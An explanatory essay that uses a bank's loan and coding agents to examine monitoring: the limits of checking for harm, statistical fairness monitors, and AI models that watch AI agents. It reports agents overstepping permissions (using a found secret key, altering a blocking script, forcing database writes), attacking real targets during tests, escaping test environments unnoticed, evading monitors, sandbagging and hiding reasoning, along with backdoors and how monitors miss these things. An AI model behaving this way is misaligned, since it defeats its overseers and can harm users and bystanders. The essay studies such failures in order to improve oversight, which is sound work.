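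The loan system illustrates the proof. Suppose a checker could determine, for any program, whether it would ever grant an unlawful loan. Take any program *P* and build a new one that runs *P* in isolation, without access to payments, and grants an unlawful loan if *P* ever finishes. The checker's answer about the new program would reveal whether *P* finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for all programs, so the checker cannot exist.

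Manuel Alfonseca, Rahwan and colleagues (2021) use the same construction in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, replacing the unlawful loan with harm to humans. They conclude that no algorithm can reliably decide whether an arbitrary program would harm people, so none can be guaranteed to contain a superintelligence by stopping it exactly when it would do harm. The proof is valid, but each of its premises is open to question when the proof is applied to real oversight.

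The theorem concerns a checker that must handle every program, whereas the bank has to check only one. A typical scoring model performs a fixed series of calculations on two hundred numbers and always finishes, and people can prove things about it. Alfonseca and colleagues reply, in effect, that a superintelligence could run any program. But a laptop can too, and the theorem applies equally to laptops, so it shows little about superintelligence in particular.

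The checker must always give a correct yes or no. A more cautious checker, which approves only the programs it can prove harmless, is logically possible. But it would also reject many harmless programs, and for a very capable system it might reject nearly everything useful.

**The program has unlimited memory.** Real computers have a finite number of possible states, so in principle one could check them all, but there are far too many for all but the simplest programs. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) gives this "state explosion" as a reason to combine checks before deployment with monitors, which analyse only the current run.

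The premise that matters most for monitoring is that the checker must predict what a program will do. It may be impossible to decide whether a program will ever grant an unlawful loan, but checking whether yesterday's log contains a loan above five times the applicant's income takes only one division per entry, even if the same program granted the loans.

*On monitorability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2024) makes a broader case, most of which also concerns prediction. The paper defines the monitorability of an AI system as the ability to observe, understand and predict its behaviour well enough to identify dangerous capabilities and intervene before harm occurs. Monitorability is high only if such predictions are accurate for all inputs. The conclusion that advanced AI has low monitorability is quite plausible by that standard, but monitors could still catch most violations of most rules. Yampolskiy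 also recommends logging and continuous monitoring after deployment.

The separate arguments vary in strength. Yampolskiy points out that human reactions are too slow, but that is a reason to automate monitoring. The paper's comparison with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle is an analogy and adds no evidence. Its point about capabilities is stronger. Developers have repeatedly found abilities in large language models that they did not train for or anticipate. Critics respond that smaller models already showed traces of these abilities, but Yampolskiy answers that this doesn't help with abilities nobody tests for. That seems right, but the claim that emergent properties cannot be detected beforehand "by definition" assumes what the paper sets out to show.

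It also cites work by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, who show that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. Anyone with a secret key can then change the model's answer by slightly altering the input. A dishonest developer could sell customers the key to the bank's loan model, and tests before deployment would not reveal the backdoor. A monitor would still catch any resulting loan above five times the borrower's income, but would miss a loan below that cap to someone unlikely to repay. The income check works because it doesn't depend on why the model approved the loan.

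The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", which Yampolskiy also discusses, is a scenario in which an AI system cooperates until it is powerful enough to stop. This possibility limits what a clean record can establish. If a system has made a million decisions without a breach, and each decision had the same independent chance of being a breach, that chance is probably below three in a million. But this bound does not apply to a system that behaves well only until some condition is met, because its chance of a breach is not the same for every decision.

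### Harm that nobody can undo

These arguments are strong when a breach is detected too late. A safety rule can be checked because a breach of it is permanent. If the harm is also permanent, proving the breach does not help the victim. The remedy is to check each action before the system carries it out, as the cap in the payment software does.

Checking in advance works less well when an action is harmful only because of what follows. A loan may be within every limit on the day it is made and still bankrupt the borrower in month 20. An AI agent might take ten steps that are each harmless but cause damage in combination. To stop the damage in time, a monitor has to forecast what the borrower or the agent will do, so monitoring is hard when prediction is hard. Statistical forecasts for lending are imperfect but useful because banks have records of millions of earlier loans, while nobody has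 such records for a new kind of agent.

A bank could let its agent act freely where staff can reverse the result and require approval in advance for everything else. The bank would then need to predict only which actions are reversible, which is easier than predicting everything the agent might do. It could still get this wrong, for example by counting every refused mortgage as reversible.

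## Estimating bias from a stream of decisions

Suppose a bank's log shows that the loan system approved 60% of last month's applicants from one group and 52% from another. Anyone with the log can calculate that 8-point gap exactly, but chance alone can produce a gap even if the system is equally likely to approve people from both groups. Individual fairness compares similar applicants, whereas a tendency to favor one group shows up only across many decisions, so the monitor has to estimate it and give an error range.

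### Measures of group fairness

Call the groups A and B. *Demographic parity* compares their approval rates:

P(granted | A) − P(granted | B)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the first term is the chance that an applicant from group A gets a loan. *Equal opportunity* makes the same comparison among people who would repay:

P(granted | would repay, A) − P(granted | would repay, B)

A bank satisfies either measure perfectly if the difference is zero, but in practice someone sets a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points. In the earlier example of two districts where 80% and 60% of applicants would repay, the monitor that raised an alarm was measuring demographic parity, where the gap was 20 points, and the other was measuring equal opportunity.

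A gap in approval rates can arise even if the bank treats both groups identically. Suppose it approves 80% of car loans and 30% of mortgages, whoever applies. If 300 people from group A want car loans and 100 want mortgages, it approves 270 of the 400. If the numbers are reversed in group B, it approves only 170, a gap of 25 percentage points. This is a case of Simpson's paradox. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) describes a measure that deals with it, *conditional statistical parity*, which compares approval rates only among people who share some legitimate factor, here the type of loan. But someone has to decide beforehand which factors are legitimate. If the bank included postcode, it could hide the discrimination that the monitor is supposed to find.

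### The bank as a Markov chain

*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) models lending as a *Markov chain*, a system that moves at random between states, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. The chain moves from a start state to an applicant, who belongs to group A or B and has a credit score from 1 to 4. It then moves to a decision, "yes" or "no", and returns to the start. The monitor has no access to the probabilities and observes a single long run of the chain.

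In the simpler version, the monitor can observe every state. To measure demographic parity, it matches each applicant from group A with one from group B. It records 1 if only the applicant from A got a loan, −1 if only the one from B did, and 0 otherwise. The average of these numbers is the estimated gap between the groups' approval rates. Because the pairs are independent, a standard formula gives the margin of error, and the monitor updates both the estimate and the margin as decisions come in. In tests on simulated lending and college admissions, each step took between 13 and 54 microseconds on average, so computing time is no obstacle.

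*Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Mallik, 2023) points out that a monitor run by an outside body will often see less than this. In the second version, the monitor cannot see credit scores. If the bank refuses someone from A with a score of 1, accepts someone from A with a score of 4 and refuses someone from B with a score of 3, the monitor receives only "A, no, A, yes, B, no". Successive observations may now depend on one another through states that the monitor cannot see, so the simple formula no longer applies. Its replacement also assumes that the system has already settled into its long-run pattern, and it requires someone to supply an upper limit on the system's *mixing time*, roughly the number of steps before its starting point stops mattering.

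This version needs far more data. In an experiment with 171 hidden states, Henzinger and colleagues used a cautious limit of about 170,600 steps. After 700 million steps the estimate had nearly converged, but the interval around it still covered every possible gap, from −100 to 100 points. Narrowing the margin for demographic parity to 10 points would take about a trillion observations, or roughly a million years at 2,000 applications a day.

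A sharper limit on the mixing time would greatly reduce the amount of data needed, which grows in proportion to that limit. For another test system, the cautious limit was 205 steps and the sharper one about 7. But I think most banks could avoid the problem for this particular measure. If applications are independent of one another, approvals within a group behave like tosses of a single coin, whatever the hidden scores are, and the simple formula works again. The assumption fails if, for example, the bank has a fixed monthly budget, because one person's loan then reduces the next person's chances.

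### Four hundred applicants per group

The simple formula comes from *Hoeffding's inequality*. If *n* independent applicants each have the same chance *p* of approval, and *p̂* is the share the bank actually approves, then

P(|*p̂* − *p*| ≥ *ε*) ≤ 2e^(−2*nε*²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to an accepted error probability *δ* and solving for *ε* gives the margin:

*ε* = √(ln(2/*δ*) / 2*n*)

A monitor observes 400 applicants from each group, with approval rates of 60% for group A and 52% for group B. For 95% confidence in the gap, each group's interval can use half of the 5% error allowance, so *δ* = 0.025 and the margin for each rate is 7.4 points. The two errors could point in opposite directions, so the margin for the gap is their sum, 14.8 points. The observed gap is 8 points, but the true gap could be anywhere from about −7 to 23. If the rule allows a gap of 5 points, the monitor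 cannot determine whether the system complies, because the system might be within the limit, break the rule badly, or even favour group B.

Showing that the gap exceeds 5 points requires a margin below 3 points, which takes about 9,740 applicants per group if the rates hold. A bank with an observed gap of zero would need about 3,510 per group to show that it complies, because its margin only has to fall below 5 points. If the observed gap were 5.5 points, a verdict would take about 350,000 applicants per group. Many real cases are probably so close to the tolerance that a monitor would not reach a verdict for as long as the bank uses the model.

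Because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any approval rates and any number of applicants, its margin is wide. The usual textbook approximation, which treats the errors as following a bell curve, gives a margin of only 6.9 points for the same data. That is narrow enough to conclude that the groups' chances differ, but not that they differ by more than 5 points. With 400 applicants per group the approximation is quite accurate, so an auditor making a single check could reasonably prefer it. Estimating the gap directly from pairs, as Henzinger and colleagues do, also gives a narrower margin than adding two separate margins, but the improvement is smaller.

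| Method, at 95% confidence | Margin with 400 per group (points) | Applicants per group to show that an 8-point gap exceeds 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bell-curve approximation, one look | 6.9 | 2,090 |
| Hoeffding on pairs, one look | 13.6 | 8,200 |
| Hoeffding on each group, one look | 14.8 | 9,740 |
| Simple split of the error allowance, valid at all times | 28.4 | 58,100 |
| Henzinger and colleagues' formula, valid at all times | 29.5 | 43,350 |

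### Looking after every decision

The last two rows are so much more demanding because they give a stronger guarantee. Let *v* be the true gap and *I*ₜ the interval after *t* observations. A monitor is *pointwise sound* if

for every *t*, P(*v* lies in *I*ₜ) ≥ 95%

and *uniformly sound* if

P(*v* lies in *I*ₜ for every *t*) ≥ 95%.

Pointwise soundness is enough for an auditor who checks once, on a date chosen in advance. A monitor checks its interval after every decision and raises an alarm the first time the whole interval lies outside the tolerance, so each check is another chance to be wrong. Suppose a bank checks a fresh set of applicants every month, using intervals that are wrong exactly 5% of the time. The chance of at least one wrong interval in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. If the monitor pools all applicants so far, successive intervals share most of their data, so the risk grows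 more slowly, but it keeps growing.

Henzinger and colleagues prove that the chance of at least one error grows to certainty over an endless run. In their example, a monitor uses Hoeffding's margin to track a fair coin. At any one moment its interval is at least 95% likely to contain the true value, but it is certain to miss that value at some point. The proof relies on a theorem about how far running averages stray, and the deviations it guarantees exceed Hoeffding's margin only after about 10¹⁷ tosses, which is more decisions than any bank will make. Hoeffding's margin is also wider than it needs to be. With the approval rates used here, the chance of an error at a single check is closer to one in ten thousand than one in twenty. The practical danger is greatest for someone who uses the narrower bell-curve interval and checks it every day.

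One remedy is to divide the 5% allowance among all future looks. If look number *t* gets the share 6/(π²*t*²), the margin after 400 pairs is 28.4 points, twice what a single look requires. Henzinger and colleagues instead group the looks into stretches of increasing length and assign part of the allowance to each stretch, which works better in long runs. A bank that needs an answer only once a month can get a smaller margin than either method gives in its first year by fixing twelve dates in advance and giving each a twelfth of the allowance. The margin with 400 pairs is then 17.6 points.

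### FairMon and the COMPAS data

In FairMon, the monitoring tool that Baumeister and colleagues built, demographic parity with a tolerance of 5 points takes one line, in which `b` stands for membership of group B and `¬b` for everyone else:

`trigger abs(granted.prob(given: b) - granted.prob(given: ¬b)) > 0.05`

FairMon recalculates and plots both probabilities as decisions arrive, and marks a violation whenever the condition becomes true. But it compares a single estimate with the tolerance, and the paper doesn't describe an error range. With approval rates of 60% and 52%, FairMon would report a violation after either 25 or 400 applicants per group, while the monitor in the worked example is still undecided.

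Users can reduce early fluctuations by adding imaginary past cases. With 100 of these per group, half of them approvals, the estimates after 400 real applicants become (240 + 50)/500 = 58% and (208 + 50)/500 = 51.6%. The gap shrinks to 6.4 points, which still triggers an alarm. This method is sensible when there is little data, but users still have to run simulations to find out how often an alarm will be wrong. In simulated hiring where men had a 50% chance and women 20%, the 2025 prototype raised alarms steadily from about the 85th time point, and it raised none when the chances were equal. In simulated university admissions, with a tolerance of 8.5 points and 54 imaginary cases, even an algorithm built to equalise acceptance rates set off 1,031 alarms over 2,000 runs of 100 applicants each.

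The main test on real data uses COMPAS, a program that scores how likely American defendants are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica studied scores from Broward County, Florida, for 2013 and 2014. It found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have received a high-risk score. Baumeister and colleagues fed the same records to their monitor in date order, as if it had been running at the time. The rule, with a tolerance of 10 points, was *equalized odds*, which extends equal opportunity by comparing the groups both among people who reoffended and among people who did not.

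The monitor produced no result for the first two years, because COMPAS predicts reoffending within two years and nobody can call a high-risk score mistaken until that time has passed. It then detected a violation in less than a month, and the gap stayed far above the tolerance. FairMon later expressed the half of the rule about reoffenders in 13 lines instead of 30, and also found violations.

The 2025 paper argues that two years without a verdict matter comparatively little for a tool in long-term use. That may be true for later defendants, but the data cover scores from 2013 and 2014, and the first verdict could not come before January 2015. The county had therefore issued every score in the data set before the monitor raised an alarm. A monitor of demographic parity could have compared the shares of high-risk scores across groups within weeks, though it would have measured a different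 kind of fairness.

### Moderation by language at Google Play

FairMon can also read the EU's DSA Transparency Database, to which platforms send their moderation decisions under the Digital Services Act. Each record is a *statement of reasons* for one decision to remove or restrict something. The European Commission's *API and Schema* includes fields for the language of the content, whether software detected it, and whether software made the decision fully, partially or not at all.

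Baumeister and colleagues compared the share of automated decisions across languages on the Google Play app store in December 2025. It stayed above 90% all month for Italian and English. For German, it varied widely and often fell below 80%, but came close to 100% at weekends. The researchers suggest that there may be too few moderators fluent in some languages and too much reliance on automation. The weekend pattern could also arise because the people who review German content have weekends off.

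The finding concerns how Google Play reached its decisions and is far from evidence of bias against speakers of any language. It is not obvious whether a user is better off with a human moderator or a program. The database also has no records of content that platforms left alone, so researchers cannot use it to calculate how likely a German item is to be removed, which they would need to test removals for demographic parity. Testing for equal opportunity would require knowing which removals were mistaken, which the records don't show. Language is also not the same as group membership. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) notes that the database must exclude personal data, so a researcher cannot look up the ethnicity or nationality of the people affected.

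The daily figures may also be based on few decisions. If Google Play made 50 decisions about German content in a day, Hoeffding's margin for that day's rate would be 19 points, more than a drop from 95% to 80%. A pattern that returns every weekend is harder to attribute to chance. The paper's appendix prints the COMPAS rule where the rule for languages should be, so readers cannot check whether the analysis counted partially automated decisions as automated.

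Platforms fill in the automation field in different ways. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, examined all 353 million records that eight social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. Facebook marked none of its decisions as fully automated, although its own transparency report put automatic removals at about 94% of the content it removed. X reported no automation in the database, but its transparency report attributed 74% of its actions against accounts to automated means. TikTok reported more automatic removal in the database (95%) than in its own report (45%), though the periods only partly overlapped.

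Language data were even scarcer. The field is optional, and only 3 of the 16 platforms that submitted records used it, none of them social media platforms. The stated reasons add little, since *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) reports that most submissions merely cite a breach of the platform's terms. These problems make a comparison within one platform, like FairMon's, safer than a comparison between platforms. They don't show that Google Play's 2025 entries are wrong, but a regulator should ask Google how it fills in the field before drawing conclusions.

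### When the system changes

All the intervals for the loan system assume that each group's chance of approval stays the same. Suppose the system treats both groups equally for the first 5,000 applicants per group, and then an update opens a gap of 12 points. After another 2,500 applicants per group, the gap over the whole record is 4 points, which is within the monitor's tolerance even though every new applicant from group B faces a gap of 12 points. FairMon lets users restrict the calculation to a recent period, which reveals the change sooner but leaves less data. With a window of 400 applicants per group, the margin is back to about 15 points.

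The bank's size therefore affects what it can find out. If 100 of its 2,000 daily applicants belong to group B, the bank needs more than three months to collect data on 9,740 of them. A small lender with ten such applicants a day would need over two and a half years, and may well have replaced the model by then.

A monitor's verdict can cover future decisions only if it assumes some kind of stability. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, prove this by comparing a system that refuses everyone until some unknown day and approves everyone afterwards with one that refuses everyone forever. Until that day the two systems produce identical records, so no monitor can put a useful interval around the long-run approval rate. The bank can make the assumption more credible by freezing the model between updates and restarting the estimate after each update, but it can't keep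 the pool of applicants from changing.

### Unknown groups and unknown outcomes

The monitor also needs each applicant's group, which banks often don't have or must guess. Suppose the groups are equally large and the records misclassify 10% of each. A true gap of 8 points, between 60% and 52%, then appears as 6.4 points, between 59.2% and 52.8%. Showing that this smaller gap exceeds 5 points takes about 44,700 applicants per group instead of 9,740. More data will not correct the error, because the interval narrows around 6.4 points. A bank whose true gap is 6 points would appear to have a gap of 4.8 and pass.

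Equal opportunity is harder to estimate, because it depends on whether refused applicants would have repaid. Suppose the bank approves 240 of 400 applicants in group A, of whom 216 repay, and 208 of 400 in group B, of whom 187 repay. The bank approved all of group A's good borrowers if none of the 160 refused applicants would have repaid, but only 57% of them (216 of 376) if all 160 would have. For group B the range is 49% to 100%. The gap could therefore be anything from 51 points in favour of A to 43 points in favour of B, before allowing for sampling error. Only trial loans to refused applicants, or an assumption about how many would have repaid, would narrow that range.

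COMPAS is easier to monitor in this respect because defendants can reoffend whatever their score. But a high score may lead a judge to keep someone in custody, where they have less opportunity to reoffend, so the score can affect the outcome the monitor checks it against.

### Choosing the measure

Even with perfect data, closing a gap on one measure can open a gap on another. Of the 1,000 applicants in each district, 200 in the first and 400 in the second would default. A bank that lends to everyone who would repay and no one else satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds, but it approves 80% of applicants in the first district and 60% in the second. It could close this demographic parity gap without refusing any good borrower by also lending to 200 people in the second district who would default. Equal opportunity would still hold, but the bank would be lending to half of the people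 in the second district who would default and none of those in the first, a 50-point gap that violates equalized odds. Another 200 people would also end up with a default on their record.

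## AI models as monitors of AI agents

Counting decisions works for a loan model because the model can only grant or refuse a loan. Suppose the bank also gives its programmers an AI agent that writes code, runs it and operates other software. In one afternoon the agent might take 300 steps in an order nobody planned, and its ordinary work requires nearly every kind of step that could do harm.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released that September, describes four cases of an agent overstepping. The agent used a secret key that it found in a program's settings, altered a script that was blocking the release of unreviewed code, wrote fake users straight into a database after the normal route had refused access, and gave a recurring helper program wider permissions than its job required. Programmers use keys, edit scripts and write to databases every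 day, so an agent banned from doing these things could do hardly any work. But if they are allowed, a monitor with a list of forbidden events would pass all four cases. The actions were wrong because the user hadn't given permission, and a monitor can find that out only by reading the conversation.

Agents produce too much text for people to read. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* reports one researcher's view, from an analysis of the Hugging Face incident, that humans can't realistically monitor agents without more AI. The usual solution is therefore to have a second AI model read and judge the record. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, says that AI companies, governments and outside organisations already use such monitors during training, testing and deployment. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder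 to monitor* (2026), the monitor is typically also a frontier agent, meaning one of the most capable available.

Such a monitor can work from a description of what users would object to, instead of an exact rule like "five times income". The description is closer to what people care about, but nobody can check the monitor's verdict with a single division, as they could with the rule.

### One case from log to review

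In the case of the secret key, the user had asked Astra to find out why people were getting duplicate notifications. Astra looked in the settings of a running service, found the key, and used it to act as that service and read messages on Slack, a workplace chat program. The log contained the user's request, Astra's reasoning, its commands and their results.

The monitor, another language model, categorised the behaviour and rated its severity 3 on a scale from 0 to 4. OpenAI defines level 3 as something a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Level 4 is for actions that are part of a wider harmful plan, and so far it has appeared only in false alarms and staged tests of the monitor.

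Astra did not read anyone's real messages, because OpenAI was replaying its staff's old tasks with simulated tools. In live use, the monitoring system also gives each problem a priority and pages the security team for those with the highest. A reviewer would need facts that the monitor lacked. For example, if the user's manager had emailed approval to use the key, the alarm was false. At a bank, the reviewer would also check whether the messages contained customers' details, because a repair that went too far could then be a data breach.

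The severity score determines how much people have to read. Among 54,218 replayed tasks, the monitor flagged 34 at level 3 and about 7,400 at levels 1 and 2, which cover lesser faults such as exaggerated claims of success. A small team can study 34 records closely but would need months for 7,400.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, received 73 flags at level 3 on the same tasks, and OpenAI takes the drop as evidence that Astra behaves better. But the monitor relied on the model's reasoning text to judge misbehaviour, and Astra writes less of it, so some of the drop could reflect missing evidence. Missing evidence probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because Astra also did better in simulated office work, where OpenAI counted outcomes such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data. Astra's rate there was 3.4%, compared with 18.8% for Sol.

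### Four sources of evidence

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, studied what such monitors depend on. Its May 2026 report, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on a literature review, the team's own analysis and interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profit organisations and universities. The accompanying summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, names four sources of evidence about an AI system: external actions, chain of thought, internal activations and communication between agents.

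*External actions* are what the agent does to its environment, such as running commands, changing files and sending messages. A monitor can read them from the log even if the model writes no reasoning. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026), a summary for other researchers, describes monitoring them as the minimum level of oversight, adequate where the harmful act is obviously incriminating. For example, a monitor doesn't need an agent's reasoning to recognize that deleting the bank's loan records is harmful.

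Actions alone often don't reveal intent. Suppose the bank asks an agent to look for bias in the loan model, and the agent reports that it found none. The record may be the same whether the agent searched badly or was *sandbagging*, the term researchers use for deliberately holding back. Actions also become less informative as the work gets harder for people to follow. A reviewer who can't understand 5,000 lines of new code won't find a flaw in it, whether an agent put it there on purpose or by mistake.

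The *chain of thought* is the text in which a model works through a task before it answers or acts. It can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out, and it helps monitors detect *reward hacking*, where a model earns a high score without doing the job properly. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and elsewhere called chain-of-thought monitoring a unique but imperfect and possibly fragile opportunity for AI safety.

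A monitor can't read reasoning that the model doesn't write down, and the reasoning it does write down can be flawed. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined an incident in which an Anthropic model, during a hacking test, tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. In replications, the model often concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. A monitor that accepted this reasoning would have classified an attack on real people as harmless.

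The chain of thought would become less useful if models needed it less, gained more control over what they write in it, or wrote in a more compressed style. The most drastic change would be *latent reasoning*, where the model does all its reasoning in internal numbers and leaves no text to read. A customer can also lose access to the text while the developer keeps it. OpenAI reports in Astra's system card that up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing when AISI tested the model on long simulated hacking tasks. A bank that rents a model and monitors it through such summaries would have the same problem.

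*Internal activations* are the numbers a model computes between its input and its output. The simplest tool for reading them is a *linear probe*, which multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. Researchers set the weights using examples they have labelled, for instance as honest or deceptive. A probe works even when the model writes nothing. Taylor reports that some production systems have begun to use simple probes, while more advanced methods remain experimental.

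But a probe may miss a kind of deception that was absent from the examples it was trained on. It also needs access to the model's activations, which a bank renting an agent over the internet normally doesn't have. Activations would become harder to interpret if models came to rely on concepts that people don't share. The experts disagreed about how far models will do this and how much it would matter.

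*Communication between agents* can reveal a plan that no single agent's log contains. One of the bank's agents might collect applicants' addresses for a map, and another might request the map to set interest rates. Each task looks ordinary, but together they could bring back the postcode effect. The monitor has to check more than the official chat, because agents can just as easily leave messages in a shared file.

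OpenAI tested this kind of contact with a simulated message board that urged agents to do improper things, such as disclosing private information. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed its instructions in 52%. Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them. OpenAI's measurements exclude contact between agents working for the same user in the same program, although staff had noticed such contact in internal testing. For now, agents exchange messages and store memories in text. If they used lists of numbers instead, or kept learning between sessions, a monitor would have much less to read.

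### What the experts expected

The May report identifies more than twenty ways oversight could degrade and rates each for likelihood and severity. "Likely" means a 55–75% chance of the problem reaching the stated severity before AI fully automates AI research. The ratings are judgements, so they are better for deciding which problem to study first than for calculating a total risk. UK AISI says that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems, but Taylor and colleagues conclude that the foundations of current oversight will probably erode unless developers intervene. The institute adds that some of this erosion could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of the relevant properties.

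The experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning will replace reasoning in text, and about whether it is enough to monitor actions and block or reverse the suspicious ones. If that is enough, developers could do without the chain of thought, but otherwise they need better evidence before deployment that the model will behave well. The experts also disagreed about models trained to be honest or to reason openly, since a model might learn to do this only in situations that resemble its training.

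The disagreement about *honeypots*, test scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, has become more pressing since May. OpenAI planted bait in very difficult hacking exercises. Sol, without its usual safeguards, made a substantial attack on the bait in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. This apparent improvement is uncertain, because Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found in other tests that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

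In AISI's simulated hacking challenges, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model considers that the setting might be simulated, as Astra often did, because their own model had reasoned the same way about real people. Their argument is convincing, although Astra might not have attacked real targets, and it makes awareness of a test a better reason to doubt good results than to excuse bad ones.

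### The measurements of late 2026

In December, AISI published measurements from its pre-release tests of new models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

The largest change is in what models can do without writing. Researchers give a model competition mathematics problems, forbid written working, and measure difficulty by how long a strong student would need. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while no model the institute had tested before got beyond about 6 minutes.

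In September, AISI first estimated the time horizon without chain of thought at 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol, measured at the difficulty where a model succeeds half the time. It warned that Astra's figure might be too high if some of the problems had been in its training data. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of tasks and estimated 15 to 40 minutes for Astra, though anything from 8 minutes to an hour was possible. The same researchers, using data up to April 2026, had expected models to reach 30 minutes only by the end of the decade.

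Planning to sabotage a bank may need a different kind of reasoning from solving a hard mathematics problem. Still, many harmful acts take less thought than a 40-minute competition problem, and for those acts a monitor can no longer rely on the model needing to write down its reasoning.

Models have also become better at controlling the reasoning they do write. In March 2026, OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, an article about tests in which a model must solve a problem while following an instruction about its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. Models struggled to do this then, but six months later Astra usually followed the instructions.

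| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics without written reasoning (minutes of student time) | 3.6 | 30.9 | AISI |
| Obeys instructions about its reasoning text | 48% | 93% | AISI |
| The same, for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (roughly, words) | 16.1% | 60.9% | OpenAI |
| Reasoning mentions being tested, in replayed staff tasks | 2.8% | 9.6% | OpenAI |

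The two organisations' figures for control differ a lot, so the trend is more informative than the level either one reports. In the December tests, models still struggled to sustain this control over tens of thousands of words. AISI also limits the finding to models given explicit instructions, and gives no figures for how often models shape their reasoning in ordinary use.

In another test, AISI ran a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, under a monitor that read only actions. The model refused to try to leave a weakly protected test environment in 64% of runs. When it did try, 45% of its attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. These undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

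OpenAI reports a "substantial decrease" in Astra's chain-of-thought monitorability. Its score combines the two kinds of error, and is essentially

(1 − miss rate) × (1 − false alarm rate).

A monitor's score is the share of violations it catches multiplied by the share of proper behaviour it leaves unflagged. A monitor that misses 10% of violations and flags 20% of proper behaviour therefore scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. A monitor that read only the reasoning scored lower on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less reasoning, and sometimes none, and the gap narrowed when Astra wrote at length.

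Astra scored higher than Sol when the monitor read only actions. In some tests, this was because Astra was more open about what had influenced its answers, but in another it was only because Astra concealed confidential figures less skilfully. When the monitor read the full record, Astra's score was generally lower. When OpenAI instructed the models to evade monitoring, Astra was much better at it than Sol.

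Astra isn't the only such model. 凤凰网科技 reports that Google DeepMind has acknowledged a decline in monitorability in Gemini 4 Argon.

### Why models write less

This seems to be partly because models are getting better in general. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models do more without written reasoning when their base model has lower *perplexity*. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Developers try to lower perplexity because that makes models more capable. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects more evidence of this relationship and asks all leading developers to publish their figures.

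OpenAI also finds that some changes to a model's architecture help it reason without text. Rewarding successful answers and training on text from other models can each increase a model's control over the text it writes. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for how easily a model can be monitored, but it expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

People disagree about whether OpenAI deliberately traded visible reasoning for better performance in Astra. TNW (2026), a technology news site, quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who found it "extremely concerning" that Astra seemed to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head". Press reports then suggested that OpenAI had used a technique that improved the model's performance but made its reasoning less visible. OpenAI disputes this and told Axios that the decline in written reasoning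 was not intentional. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting".

In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architecture doesn't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning text. But architecture may still have helped Astra do without the text, which is the ability Greenblatt was worried about. For a bank deciding whether to use the model, the developer's intentions matter less than whether the next model will write out even less of its reasoning.

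### What monitors still catch

Monitors that read everything did well in several of OpenAI's tests, even when OpenAI had told Astra to misbehave. Such a monitor caught every successful attack on the planted bait, and almost every run in a test of sabotage inside a copy of OpenAI's systems. It also always detected when Astra secretly worked on a long mathematics problem. This last result suggests that Astra can't yet hide long reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so the danger is mainly misbehaviour that needs little reasoning.

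These monitors had an advantage because the researchers had set them up to detect a particular kind of misbehaviour and were not much concerned about false alarms. OpenAI's production monitor has to look for every kind of misbehaviour at once, and it sometimes failed to give sabotage the highest priority. It was worst at detecting deliberate underperformance, and OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't catch this reliably. A bank's monitor would also have to look for every kind of misbehaviour, since the bank can't know in advance which rule its agent will break.

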